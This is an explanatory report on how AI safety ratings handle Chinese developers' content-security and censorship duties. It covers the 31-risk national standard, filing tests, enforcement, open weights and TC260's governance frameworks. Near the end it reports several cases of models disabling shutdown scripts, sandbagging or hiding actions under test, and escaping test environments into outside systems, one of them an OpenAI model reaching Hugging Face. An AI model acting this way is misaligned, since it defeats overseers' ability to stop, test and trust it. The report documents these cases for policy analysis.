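# Content security and censorship in safety ratings of Chinese AI developers

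## Two meanings of AI safety and a rater's three choices

AI safety ratings grade the companies building advanced AI on how well they guard against the harm their systems could do. Several of the rated companies are Chinese, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, the Beijing developer formerly called Zhipu AI. Chinese law holds them to rules on content security, which means keeping illegal, politically forbidden and otherwise harmful material out of an AI service's output. The rules cover pornography, defamation and discrimination, as well as criticism of Communist Party rule. Chinese officials use the same word for content security and for preventing AI disasters, and English translations often render it as "safety". Western raters mostly use "safety" to mean preventing disasters. A rater therefore has to decide whether a Chinese developer's content security work counts as safety work and,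 if so, whether all of it counts in the company's favour.

### The word anquan

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security". DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025), an explainer from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, gives the compounds for "national security" and "cybersecurity" as everyday examples. In English, "safety" roughly concerns unintended accidents and failures, while "security" concerns deliberate attack. A translator has to choose one, and English readers will infer from that choice what kind of danger the text is about.

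Translators have rendered *anquan* in the same text as both "security" and "safety". The main technical document on content security for chatbots is a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which sets basic *anquan* requirements for generative AI services. Its own English title uses "security". Translators at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University research group, mostly wrote "safety" because they judged that the drafters were mainly discussing accidents and unforeseen problems and said little about sabotage. The standard's list of dangers opens with incitement to subvert state power, which a reader would not expect from either English word.

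TC260, the standards committee responsible for that document, later put "Safety" in the English title of its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The government released the framework at the opening of China Cybersecurity Week, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The framework's *anquan* risks include models that deceive their testers or hide their abilities, leaks of personal data, automated cyberattacks, and foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips. An English-speaking safety researcher would recognise deceptive models as a safety risk but would probably class export controls as trade policy.

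*Anquan* also has a political sense. The *Security* entry in Decoding China, an online guide to official Chinese terms, describes protecting the Party's ruling position as the primary goal of China's "comprehensive national security". Xi Jinping regularly calls for balancing development and *anquan*, so an official who uses the word in an AI policy is also echoing him.

The choice of translation affects what a reader takes a Chinese document to promise. The newsletter *AI Safety in China* reports that China's most important political meeting of 2024 made "instituting oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI" a national priority. To a Western safety researcher, that sounds like a plan to test powerful models for dangerous behaviour, but with "security" in place of "safety" it sounds like a plan to protect the state. The meeting classed the goal as a matter of national security and public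 safety, next to cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters, so both readings are possible.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Huawei, signed a set of commitments whose English version uses the phrase "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, saw a "strong similarity" to international thinking about safeguards against catastrophic AI risks. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda, disagreed. Colville noted that ten of the signatories had contributed to the content security standard, and concluded that the pledge probably carried the standard's meaning, with political security first. The overlap shows that the signatories knew the content rules well, but it doesn't settle what they meant by the pledge, because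 one company can work on both content security and catastrophic risks. Some Chinese testing bodies do both. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes institutes that check models for outputs harmful to China's national image and for advice on making dangerous chemicals.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, acknowledged in Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024) that it is sometimes unclear which sense a policy document or industry paper uses. His newsletter, ChinAI, uses "safety/security", so readers have to judge the meaning from context.

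### Who sets the content rules

The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls it the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. Before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company must file it with the CAC, a process that includes a security assessment.

National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) works under the CAC and writes the technical standards. The China Media Project describes its task as turning cybersecurity policy from the top into detail that people in the industry can follow. One of its earlier standards explained how to build a "clean" training dataset, meaning one without sensitive political content.

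The core socialist values are twelve values, including prosperity, patriotism, democracy and the rule of law, that the Party has promoted since 2012. Chinese law requires generative AI services to uphold them. For developers, the phrase matters mainly as a heading for forbidden content. The State Administration for Market Regulation's standard lists 31 risks in five groups, and the first group is content that violates the core socialist values. That group includes incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the national image, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. The other groups are discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine. Sheehan and Singer judge that the wish to control political content has been the main driver of China's binding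 AI rules so far, and that worries about data privacy, discrimination and jobs have played a smaller part.

### What a safety rating is

A rater grades a company's conduct with a rubric, which consists of a list of criteria, a scale for grading each one, and weights for how much each one counts toward the total. The rater needs evidence on every criterion, usually from the company's own publications and outside tests.

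A prominent example is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The summer 2026 edition covers nine companies, three of them Chinese, and has 37 indicators in six domains. Institute staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026 from public material, such as research papers and benchmark results, and from a survey of the companies. Seven experts then gave each company a letter grade in each domain, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each piece of evidence. The institute converted the grades to numbers on the US grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0, and averaged them.

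The Future of Life Institute divides the indicators as follows.

| Domain | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Information Sharing | 10 |
| Current Harms | 9 |
| Risk Assessment | 6 |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 |
| Existential Safety | 4 |
| Governance & Accountability | 4 |

Content security work would most naturally earn marks under Current Harms, which has about a quarter of the indicators. Much of the rest covers how the company handles catastrophic risk (mass harm through weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control) and how open it is about this. The reviewers look for tests of dangerous capabilities, thresholds that trigger safeguards when a model becomes too capable, and a named person or body with the power to stop a release.

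This emphasis comes partly from the Western debate about AI safety, which grew out of the fear of systems that people cannot control. A contributor to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* finds that a stress on existential risk from superintelligence still sets that debate apart from the Chinese one. The raters also had little law to measure American companies against. When the institute published its previous edition in December 2025, its president, Max Tegmark, complained that American AI companies were "less regulated than restaurants", as The American Bazaar reported. Raters could, however, examine companies' voluntary promises. Many of these date from an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, where developers including Zhipu AI signed commitments on frontier AI safety. Raters have since spent much of their effort checking whether companies keep such promises. Axios'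 *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the summer index as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had put anything durable in its place.

Chinese developers don't fit this template well. They do much of what they call *anquan* work because the CAC requires it, and the reviewers of the summer index said that the three Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected their regulatory environment.

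### Three classes of control

A content control is any measure that limits what a model or service will say, whatever the reason. Examples include removing material from the training data, blocking certain words in a user's question, and training a model to refuse or to give a set answer. These measures can be sorted by what they protect into political, ordinary-harm and catastrophic-risk controls.

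Political controls protect the state, the Party or official positions from criticism or discussion. In 2025 the China Media Project asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programmes. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1-0528 named none and gave stock statements about the government's work for the culture of every ethnic group. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some programmes and praised official efforts. The researchers used the DeepSeek model through a third-party provider, which suggests that the control was in the model itself and not only in DeepSeek's app. Researchers can show that a control exists by asking a single question, but they can't measure how often it operates that way.

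Ordinary-harm controls guard against harms that most countries recognise, such as fraud, child abuse material and encouragement of suicide. The Chinese standard contains many of these controls, including ones against pornography and content that endangers another person's physical or mental health. A chatbot that declines to encourage a suicidal user would therefore satisfy both the Chinese rules and most Western raters. Commenting on an earlier version of the standard, CSET also distinguished risks "widely recognized internationally" from others specific to the tightly censored Chinese internet.

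Catastrophic-risk controls limit what a model can contribute to mass harm. In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify it. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training material and from the simulated tasks the model practised on, while keeping general coding skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. The model still beat its predecessor, so the filter reduced its hacking ability without removing it.

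A control's class depends on what it blocks in practice, and official headings are a poor guide to that. The China Media Project reports that a set of sample test questions treats academic research and public artworks as possible instances of "terrorism and extremism", a heading that looks like an ordinary-harm or even a catastrophic-risk category. It also reports that a key body in the drafting of the standard helped write the questions, and that their sellers marketed them as a supplement to the standard.

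Outsiders find it hard to separate the two kinds of safety work because both use the same tools. The Chinese standard tells providers to filter all training data with keywords, automatic classifiers and manual spot checks to remove "illegal and unhealthy information". Moonshot also filtered its training data, for a purpose that nearly any safety researcher would approve of. Sheehan and Singer found the same technique in the previous version of TC260's framework, which recommends excluding sensitive data on missiles and on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Refusals are just as hard to interpret. If a model refuses eighty of a hundred forbidden questions, a tester can learn little about the company's priorities without reading the questions. The standard's pass mark has the same problem. It is the share of sampled answers free of all 31 risks, so an obscene answer lowers it as much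 as a separatist one.

### Credit, ignore or count against

A rater can do three things with content controls.

A rater can credit content-security measures as safety work. A completed CAC filing, a large bank of test questions and a low rate of forbidden output would then raise the company's grade, just as a published test for bioweapons knowledge would.

If a rater ignores content security by leaving it out of the rubric, two companies that are otherwise alike would receive the same grade, even if one had a thousand people working on content security and the other had none.

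A rater can count content controls against the company, treating them as a harm to its users and lowering the grade. Hardly anyone would do this for a filter that blocks child abuse material, so in practice the choice concerns political controls. It appeals to those who see the Chinese usage of "safety" as part of the problem. Open Forum's *'AI safety' also means protection from authoritarian abuse*, for instance, presents research on AI in Chinese policing and courts and concludes that the government's definition of AI safety puts the security of the regime first.

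A rater can make different choices for different classes of control. For example, the rater could credit ordinary-harm controls, ignore political ones and give the most weight to catastrophic-risk controls, or could penalise political controls and credit the rest. Treating the classes differently requires telling them apart, so the rater needs evidence about what each filter and refusal is for.

When a rubric does not mention political controls, reviewers may still take them into account. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index set their own weights, so each may treat these controls differently. One might read a Chinese company's thorough filtering as diligence, and another might mark the company down for it. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers could not see this disagreement in the published average.

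## What Chinese content rules require of a developer

When a Chinese company offers the Chinese public a chatbot built on its own language model, its duties begin with the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a regulation that seven central government bodies issued in July 2023 and that took effect that August. Article 4 requires the chatbot to uphold the core socialist values. It also requires the company to prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property, and protect other people's health, reputation and privacy. Article 9 gives the company the legal responsibility of a producer of online content for what its chatbot writes.

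Article 17 also requires a security assessment and a filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, found that this phrase generally covers every generative AI product open to the public. Bit Wise interviewed several Chinese lawyers with direct experience of filings between April and June 2024.

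The Interim Measures contain no test or pass mark. Both come from the national standard on generative AI described earlier, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025. It is based on TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document usually cited as TC260-003, but omits that document's short reference to frontier risks such as self-replicating models.

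### The 31 risks

The standard's list of risks closely follows the order of Article 4. The standard requires the developer to write a minimum number of test questions for each risk, and to block a minimum number of keywords for the 17 risks in the first two groups.

| Group, in the standard's order | Risks | Number of risks | Keywords per risk | Test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core socialist values | Subversion of state power; harm to national security, interests or image; separatism and harm to unity or stability; terrorism or extremism; ethnic hatred; violence, obscenity or pornography; false and harmful information; other content the law prohibits | 8 | 200 | 50 |
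| Discrimination | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health; other discrimination | 9 | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations | Infringing intellectual property; breaching business ethics; disclosing trade secrets; unfair competition; other violations | 5 | None | 20 |
| Rights of others | Harm to physical or mental health; unauthorised use of a likeness; harm to reputation; harm to honour; invasion of privacy; misuse of personal information; other rights | 7 | None | 20 |
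| Reliability in sensitive services | Grossly inaccurate content; content too unreliable to help the user | 2 | None | 20 |

Three of the 31 risks are explicitly political: subversion, harm to national security or image, and separatism or harm to unity. Another three, the bans on extremism, false information and "other" illegal content, can protect either the public or the official account of events. The remaining 25 cover ordinary harms, though a few, such as unfair competition and unhelpful answers, fit that category loosely. A rater could therefore count either three or six political risks.

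Under the political items in the sample test questions that the China Media Project examined, advocacy of human rights can count as a threat to state power, negative foreign opinion of China as a national security risk, and Taiwan's democratisation as harm to national unity.

The political items also carry more weight than their number suggests. The totals below add up the minimums, including those for a separate list of questions the model must refuse.

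| Class | Risks | Minimum keywords | Minimum test questions | Minimum questions to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 3 | 600 | 150 | 60 |
| Either, depending on use | 3 | 600 | 150 | 60 |
| Ordinary harm | 25 | 1,300 | 830 | 220 |
| Total | 31 | 2,500 | 1,130 | 340 |

The three political risks make up a tenth of the list but about a quarter of the required keywords. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's explainer on the 2024 draft, concluded that political censorship was the bottom line, partly because the keyword and refusal requirements cover only the first two groups of risks. The numbers support a more modest claim, because the second group is discrimination, which has more risks than the first, and most of the required questions concern ordinary harms even on the wider count of political risks.

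### Data, keywords and question banks

The company first chooses its training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a website, a data vendor or an open dataset, it checks a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample contains illegal or unhealthy information, meaning any of the 29 risks in the first four groups, the company may not collect from that source. After collecting, it samples the data again and may not train on it if the sample exceeds the same limit. For example, if a web forum has 38 bad pages in the first sample of 1,000 and 61 in the second, the company may collect the forum's pages but may not train on them.

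The remaining data is filtered and must then pass two checks. In the first, people read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and 96% must be clean. In the second, keyword tools and classifiers scan at least a tenth of the data, and 98% must be clean. A company that also trains on images, audio or video repeats both checks for each type.

A companion standard covers pre-training and fine-tuning data in more detail. CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training* is an English translation of the draft. CSET had not found a public copy of the final text when it published the translation.

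Outsiders have reason to doubt how strictly companies follow the data rules. In an April 2024 article, Alibaba asked for lighter control of training data and more reliance on output controls. Bit Wise also cites an anonymous Beijing tech worker who argued that companies could train on forbidden data and hide it from regulators. CSET's translators similarly doubted that the final standard's stricter measures are enforceable, given how hard Chinese companies compete and how quickly they update their models.

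The standard also covers the people who write and grade example answers for training. It separates examples that teach the model a skill from examples that make its answers safer, and a reviewer has to approve every safety example. A draft of a more detailed standard on this work would have required at least 30% of the examples to be safety examples.

The company also needs a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries, updated at least once a week. It uses the library to screen training data, users' questions and the chatbot's answers. The minimums for each risk add up to only 2,500 entries, so the company decides what the other 7,500 cover.

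For testing, the developer must build a bank of at least 2,000 questions that could draw out any of the 31 risks, in every language the chatbot supports, and update it at least monthly. Here too, the minimums fix the subject of only 1,130 questions and leave the rest open.

Two more lists, also updated monthly, test refusals with at least 500 questions each. The first contains questions the model must refuse, with at least 20 for each risk in the first two groups. The second contains questions it must answer, with at least 20 on each of these topics: China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health.

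The second list stops a developer from avoiding politics by having its chatbot refuse every question about China. The standard requires a chatbot to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously try to draw out illegal content, and to answer all others. The answers must still be free of all 31 risks, so political control can take the form of an approved answer as well as a refusal. When the China Media Project asked Zhipu's GLM-4.5 a sample question about Taiwan's democratisation, the model replied that there was no such process, which a tester who counted only refusals would have missed.

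### A passing and a failing test

Once the lists are ready, the company tests its own model. It draws at least 1,000 questions from the main bank and has people judge the answers, then does the same with automatic tools. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks each time. People also test at least 300 questions from each refusal list. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions from the first list and no more than 5% of those from the second.

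The table shows invented results for two chatbots trained on the same data.

| Check | Pass mark | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad items in a sample from each data source | At most 5% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Clean training items, 4,000 read by people | At least 96% (3,840) | 3,880 | 3,880 |
| Clean training items, automatic scan of a tenth | At least 98% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Clean answers to 1,000 questions, judged by people | At least 90% (900) | 934 | 962 |
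| Clean answers to 1,000 questions, judged automatically | At least 90% (900) | 921 | 955 |
| Refusals on 300 questions to refuse | At least 95% (285) | 288 | 297 |
| Refusals on 300 questions to answer | At most 5% (15) | 11 | 24 |
| Result | All marks met | Pass | Fail |

Chatbot B gives cleaner answers than chatbot A but fails because it refused 8% of the questions it should have answered. A chatbot that gave 880 clean answers out of 1,000 (88%) would also fail, however well it did on the refusal lists.

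The pass marks apply to total scores, so a model can do very badly on a single risk and still pass. If a bank of 2,000 questions has the minimum 50 on separatism, a random draw of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. A model that gave a forbidden answer to all 25 would lose 2.5 percentage points and could still give another 75 bad answers. The same is true of the refusal test. If 20 of the 500 questions to refuse concern separatism, a draw of 300 would include about 12 of them. A model could answer all 12 and still pass, because it is allowed 15 misses.

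The company also writes the questions and judges the answers. It may hire an outside agency, but Bit Wise reported that essentially no developer had done so. The China Media Project describes the question bank as a form of red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Bit Wise points out that the standard requires only simple questions and answers and doesn't ask testers to trick the model, so a model could pass and still answer a forbidden question that a user rephrased as academic research. Two companies that both report 95% clean answers may have used questions of very different difficulty, so a rater can't rank them on those figures.

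### Filing and government testing

The prefix GB/T marks a recommended national standard, which has no legal force of its own. This one is binding in practice because a company that ignored it would have to persuade the regulator to accept something else in its filing. Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a security assessment but does not explain how to do one, and according to its introduction, the standard is meant to support filing, testing and evaluation. A filing includes a security self-assessment report, the user agreement, the data annotation rules, the list of blocked keywords and the set of test questions. The standard gives the specifications for the last three.

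Provincial CAC offices often demand higher scores than the published minimums, according to NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services. It advises clients to write 5,000 to 10,000 test questions instead of 2,000, and to show a refusal rate of at least 97% on the first refusal list, where the standard requires 95%.

The government then does its own testing. According to lawyers Bit Wise interviewed, the company first registers its algorithm, which is largely a formality, and then begins a much harder procedure for large models. It creates test accounts so that the provincial cyberspace office can question the model before launch. If officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes over several rounds. Some lawyers believed that the CAC had outsourced the tests to other agencies. Accounts differed on whether provincial offices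 test models themselves or pass the documents to Beijing, and practice may vary by province.

The CAC has not published what it tests. Everyone Bit Wise spoke to agreed that content security comes first. Their agreement is better evidence of the regulator's priorities than the layout of the standard, but it comes from a handful of lawyers in 2024. Content security also includes pornography as well as politics.

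Scholars disagree about whether to call this a registration or a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many companies only had to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan argued that regulators were running something closer to a licensing system, because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied. The account of repeated testing supports Sheehan. One lawyer explained that a company can't formally fail but can remain stuck in repeated testing for a long time.

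Nobody outside the government can calculate a failure rate, because the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) publishes only the filings it accepts. Accepted filings grew quickly from 190 in August 2024 to 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC's latest notice of newly filed services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives a total of 1,245 by October 31, 2026. By then, another 955 applications had gone through a lighter local registration, open to products that call an already filed model. The head of the CAC promised in August 2024 to simplify the process, but the figures don't show whether the growth came from easier approval or more applicants.

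Raters can easily verify a filing because the CAC requires live products to display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number. The number shows that the product met the regulator's demands at the time, but not what it scored or how many rounds the filing took.

### Duties after launch

Once the chatbot is live, the company must screen what users type, employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service, and handle complaints. It must also publish a rule for suspending users who repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy material. If the chatbot produces illegal content, Article 14 of the Interim Measures requires the company to stop the output, remove it, retrain the model and report to the authorities. The company must repeat the safety assessment after an important update, though the standard doesn't define "important".

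The company must also label its output. The Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (GB 45438-2025) has been mandatory since September 1, 2025. It provides for explicit labels that users can see and implicit labels in a file's metadata that identify the provider. The visible label must remain when a user downloads or exports the content. These rules help people recognise synthetic material and trace its origin, whatever its subject, so they are closer to anti-fraud measures than to political controls, though the tracing could also help the authorities find the source of political material.

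Some newer duties deal almost entirely with ordinary harms. Since July 15, 2026, providers of human-like companion chatbots have had to tell users that they are talking to an AI and have been barred from offering virtual intimate relationships to minors. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026), a news summary, describes these rules and the year's penalties.

### Penalties and enforcement

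The April 2023 draft of the Interim Measures set fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism* reported that the final text dropped that figure. Article 21 instead refers regulators to other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws don't cover a violation, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem, and can suspend the service if it refuses or the case is serious. Mills reports that an amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026, raised the maximum fine for serious violations to 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million), so developers can in effect face a larger fine than the one in the draft.

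The labelling rules and the national standard took effect in the autumn of 2025, and Mills describes 2026 as the year the CAC turned to active enforcement. In April 2026 the CAC directed local offices to act against the apps Jianying, Maoxiang and Jimeng AI for failing to label AI-generated content. The apps received warnings and orders to fix the problem.

A nationwide campaign against the misuse of AI ran through the summer. According to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), by early September authorities had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against over 49,000 accounts and more than 2,400 websites and apps. The campaign officially targeted false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and content harmful to minors. The CAC also said that ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu had tightened their review of training data and output for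 their respective chatbots, Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot.

These totals are hard to use in a rating. A July bulletin from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree, *人工智能月刊* (2026), gives more than 6 million items and 14,000 AI products for the campaign's first phase alone. The later count is smaller, so the two can't come from the same running total, and adding them could count the same cases twice. Much of the campaign also concerned social media accounts and small apps, and those cases reveal little about how any large developer trains its models.

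Xinhua's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026) lists ten CAC enforcement cases from September, two of them about generative AI. A Sichuan company ran a mini-program, a small app inside WeChat, that produced text and images with neither kind of label and without the required security assessment. The authorities ordered the mini-program offline. A Jiangsu company ran two websites that passed users' questions to several other companies' models, also without an assessment. The authorities warned the company, ordered it to correct the problem, and disciplined the people responsible. Neither company was fined, though others on the list were fined for data breaches and unlawful data transfers.

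Both companies had skipped a procedure. The authorities cited a "content security risk" without giving an example of forbidden output, and the published summary mentions no political answer in either case. This fits a system in which officials settle most disputes over political content before launch, when they can delay a filing until the model's answers satisfy them. Published penalties are therefore a poor measure of how much political control a developer applies.

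### Public services and open weights

Many Chinese developers run a chatbot in China and also publish open weights, and the law appears to treat the two differently. Under Article 2, the Interim Measures apply only to services that generate content for the public in mainland China. Companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public are exempt. Article 22 counts access through a programming interface (API) as a service. Neither article mentions open weights, but the natural reading is that uploading them is not a generative AI service, because the developer isn't generating anything for the person who downloads them.

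Anyone who uses the weights to run a public chatbot in China becomes a provider, with a provider's duties. The Jiangsu case shows that a company can't leave those duties to the firm that made the model. HexCode (2026), in *Key Takeaways from the CAC’s Latest Enforcement Cases*, a newsletter on Chinese data law, reaches the same conclusion but notes that not every product that calls someone else's model needs its own security assessment. TC260-003 required services built on another company's model to use a filed one, but the draft of the national standard dropped that clause.

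| Duty | Chatbot open to the mainland public | Weights published for download only | Another company's public service in China using those weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security assessment and filing | Yes | No | Yes, or local registration if it calls a filed model |
| Question banks and pass marks | Yes, through the filing | No | Yes, if it files |
| Screening of users' questions | Yes | No | Yes |
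| Labels on output | Yes | No | Yes |

A model installed on a phone falls between the first two columns. The standard classifies it as a service, so the provider must build in a security module that checks output against a keyword library and keeps safety logs. The provider must also update the library whenever the phone is online. The CAC's latest notice lists three phone-based services among the new filings. Someone who downloads open weights to a laptop gets no such module.

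Open weights can still carry the effects of the content rules. The standard's 90% mark applies to what the model produces before any other processing, so a developer can't pass just by blocking bad answers in the app. It has to change the model's own behaviour, through its training data or later fine-tuning. If the developer then publishes the same weights, users whom the Interim Measures don't cover get the same behaviour. This would explain why DeepSeek's R1-0528 gave a stock official answer about Uyghur culture when the China Media Project reached it through an outside host. A developer is free to publish a differently trained version, since the filing concerns the service it runs in China.

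## What Chinese rules and firms do about catastrophic risk

A company can meet every published requirement for filing a chatbot without testing whether its model would resist a shutdown command or help someone make a biological weapon. The national standard lists 31 risks but does not mention weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks or loss of human control. A question about nerve agents could fall under terrorism or other content the law prohibits, but the company writes its own questions and may never include one. A rater has to look for evidence of catastrophic-risk practice in the advisory documents that Chinese regulators publish and in what companies promise and disclose about their own models.

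### The passage TC260 dropped

In February 2024, TC260 asked developers to pay attention to long-term dangers, such as models that can deceive people, copy or modify themselves, write malware, or create biological and chemical weapons. The request appeared in TC260-003, a technical document that companies used to prepare their filings. Bit Wise noted that the main text went into no further detail, which left developers without a test to run or a threshold to meet. The draft national standard of May 2024 omitted the passage, and so did the final text.

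The drafters may have removed the passage because nobody could enforce it. Unlike most of the standard's tests, an instruction to watch for self-replication includes no number. They may also have cared less about these dangers than about the 31 risks for which they set minimums. Whatever the reason, developers don't have to mention frontier risks in their filing papers, so a rater can learn nothing about those risks from a CAC filing number.

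### Frameworks 1.0 and 2.0

TC260 returned to the subject on September 9, 2024, when it released its first AI Safety Governance Framework. The committee wrote it to carry out the government's Global AI Governance Initiative and to build consensus among governments, companies and researchers, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), an English edition from a European standards project in China. Geopolitechs' newsletter article *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the framework as a "toolbox" rather than a new hard law, valuable mainly as groundwork for more detailed rules.

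Framework 1.0 was the first of these documents to explicitly describe a loss-of-control scenario, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report published by The Straits Times. TC260 wrote that it could not rule out that a future AI would obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and so compete with humans for control.

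Framework 2.0, from September 2025, added a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence to that scenario. It also added a governing principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control", which was meant to guard against threats to human survival, according to a commentary on the regulator's website. Sheehan and Singer report that TC260 also proposed that people keep the final decision at critical stages of an AI system, and that operators have circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

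TC260 also said more about weapons in 2.0, warning that extremist groups might obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons through AI systems, especially those that look up documents before answering. It proposed keeping such material out of the training data. Sheehan and Singer called this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that AI systems are trained on knowledge with both civilian and military uses. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote an official explainer, counted the extreme risks among the most important additions.

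The advice on open weights was much thinner. TC260 recognised that a defect in an open model can spread to everything built on it, and that open models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". It recommended stronger assessment of how flaws spread, but Sheehan and Singer found this countermeasure unsatisfying. The gap matters for safety ratings because many leading Chinese developers publish their weights.

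### Framework 3.0

TC260 released Framework 3.0 on September 14, 2026. The drafters included the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, research institutes and companies, according to the official release notice (新华网, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). The CAC guided the work.

TC260's Framework 1.0 sorted risks into two classes, inherent and application, and Framework 2.0 added a third, derivative. Dangers that a Western safety researcher would group together are spread across all three.

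| Class | What it covers | Items relevant to catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Flaws in models, algorithms, data, and computing infrastructure | Models that take permissions or resources without authorisation, deceive testers, hide abilities or refuse instructions; open models whose safeguards users can remove |
| Application | Misuse and failure when people put AI to use | Agents that exceed their permissions; robots that cause physical harm; AI-assisted and autonomous cyberattacks |
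| Derivative | Wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics | AI that escapes human control |

TC260's most concrete passage on loss of control is a boxed note under the inherent risks. Citing industry reports, TC260 describes models that edited or disabled a shutdown script to keep working after a user ordered them to stop. Other models recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Some broke out of a test environment to improve their scores and intruded into real outside systems. The last case resembles a summer 2026 incident in which an experimental OpenAI model escaped a cybersecurity test and infiltrated Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. TC260 concludes that such behaviour threatens people's ability to control and interrupt a system and makes safety tests less reliable.

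In the preface to its revised framework, TC260 discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. The committee writes that AI already shows this self-accelerating tendency and that people need to watch whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed human foresight and control. The preface explains why TC260 revised the framework, but it doesn't specify what developers should measure or when they should stop.

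In its opening principles, TC260 also calls for active research into shared rules on "catastrophic risks", and lists threats to human survival beside threats to national security and the public interest. In the same paragraph, it names innovation as the first priority. Sheehan and Singer had similarly judged in 2025 that Chinese policy gave development more weight than risk in both rhetoric and practice.

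In its section on cyberattacks, TC260 warns that people can now launch complex attacks by giving instructions in ordinary language, that defences based on fixed rules may fail, and that an agent pursuing a legitimate task may decide by itself to launch an attack. Part of this concern is about foreign models. The day before the release, State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger China's critical infrastructure, The Straits Times reported. Official alarm about AI-driven hacking is therefore weak evidence that Chinese developers test their own models for it.

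### Grading risks and controlling agents

TC260 grades a risk by where people use the system, how intelligent it is, and how widely they use it. Measures should match the grade. These factors first appeared in version 2.0, and ten days after its release TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading. The grading principles have their own appendix in version 3.0.

The leading Western companies usually build their frameworks around thresholds for particular dangerous capabilities, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches one. Under TC260's factors, by contrast, a very capable model with few users could receive a lower grade than a weaker one with millions. The scheme also fits open weights badly. Before release, a developer can measure the model's intelligence but can't know the other two factors,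 which are where people will use the model and how many will.

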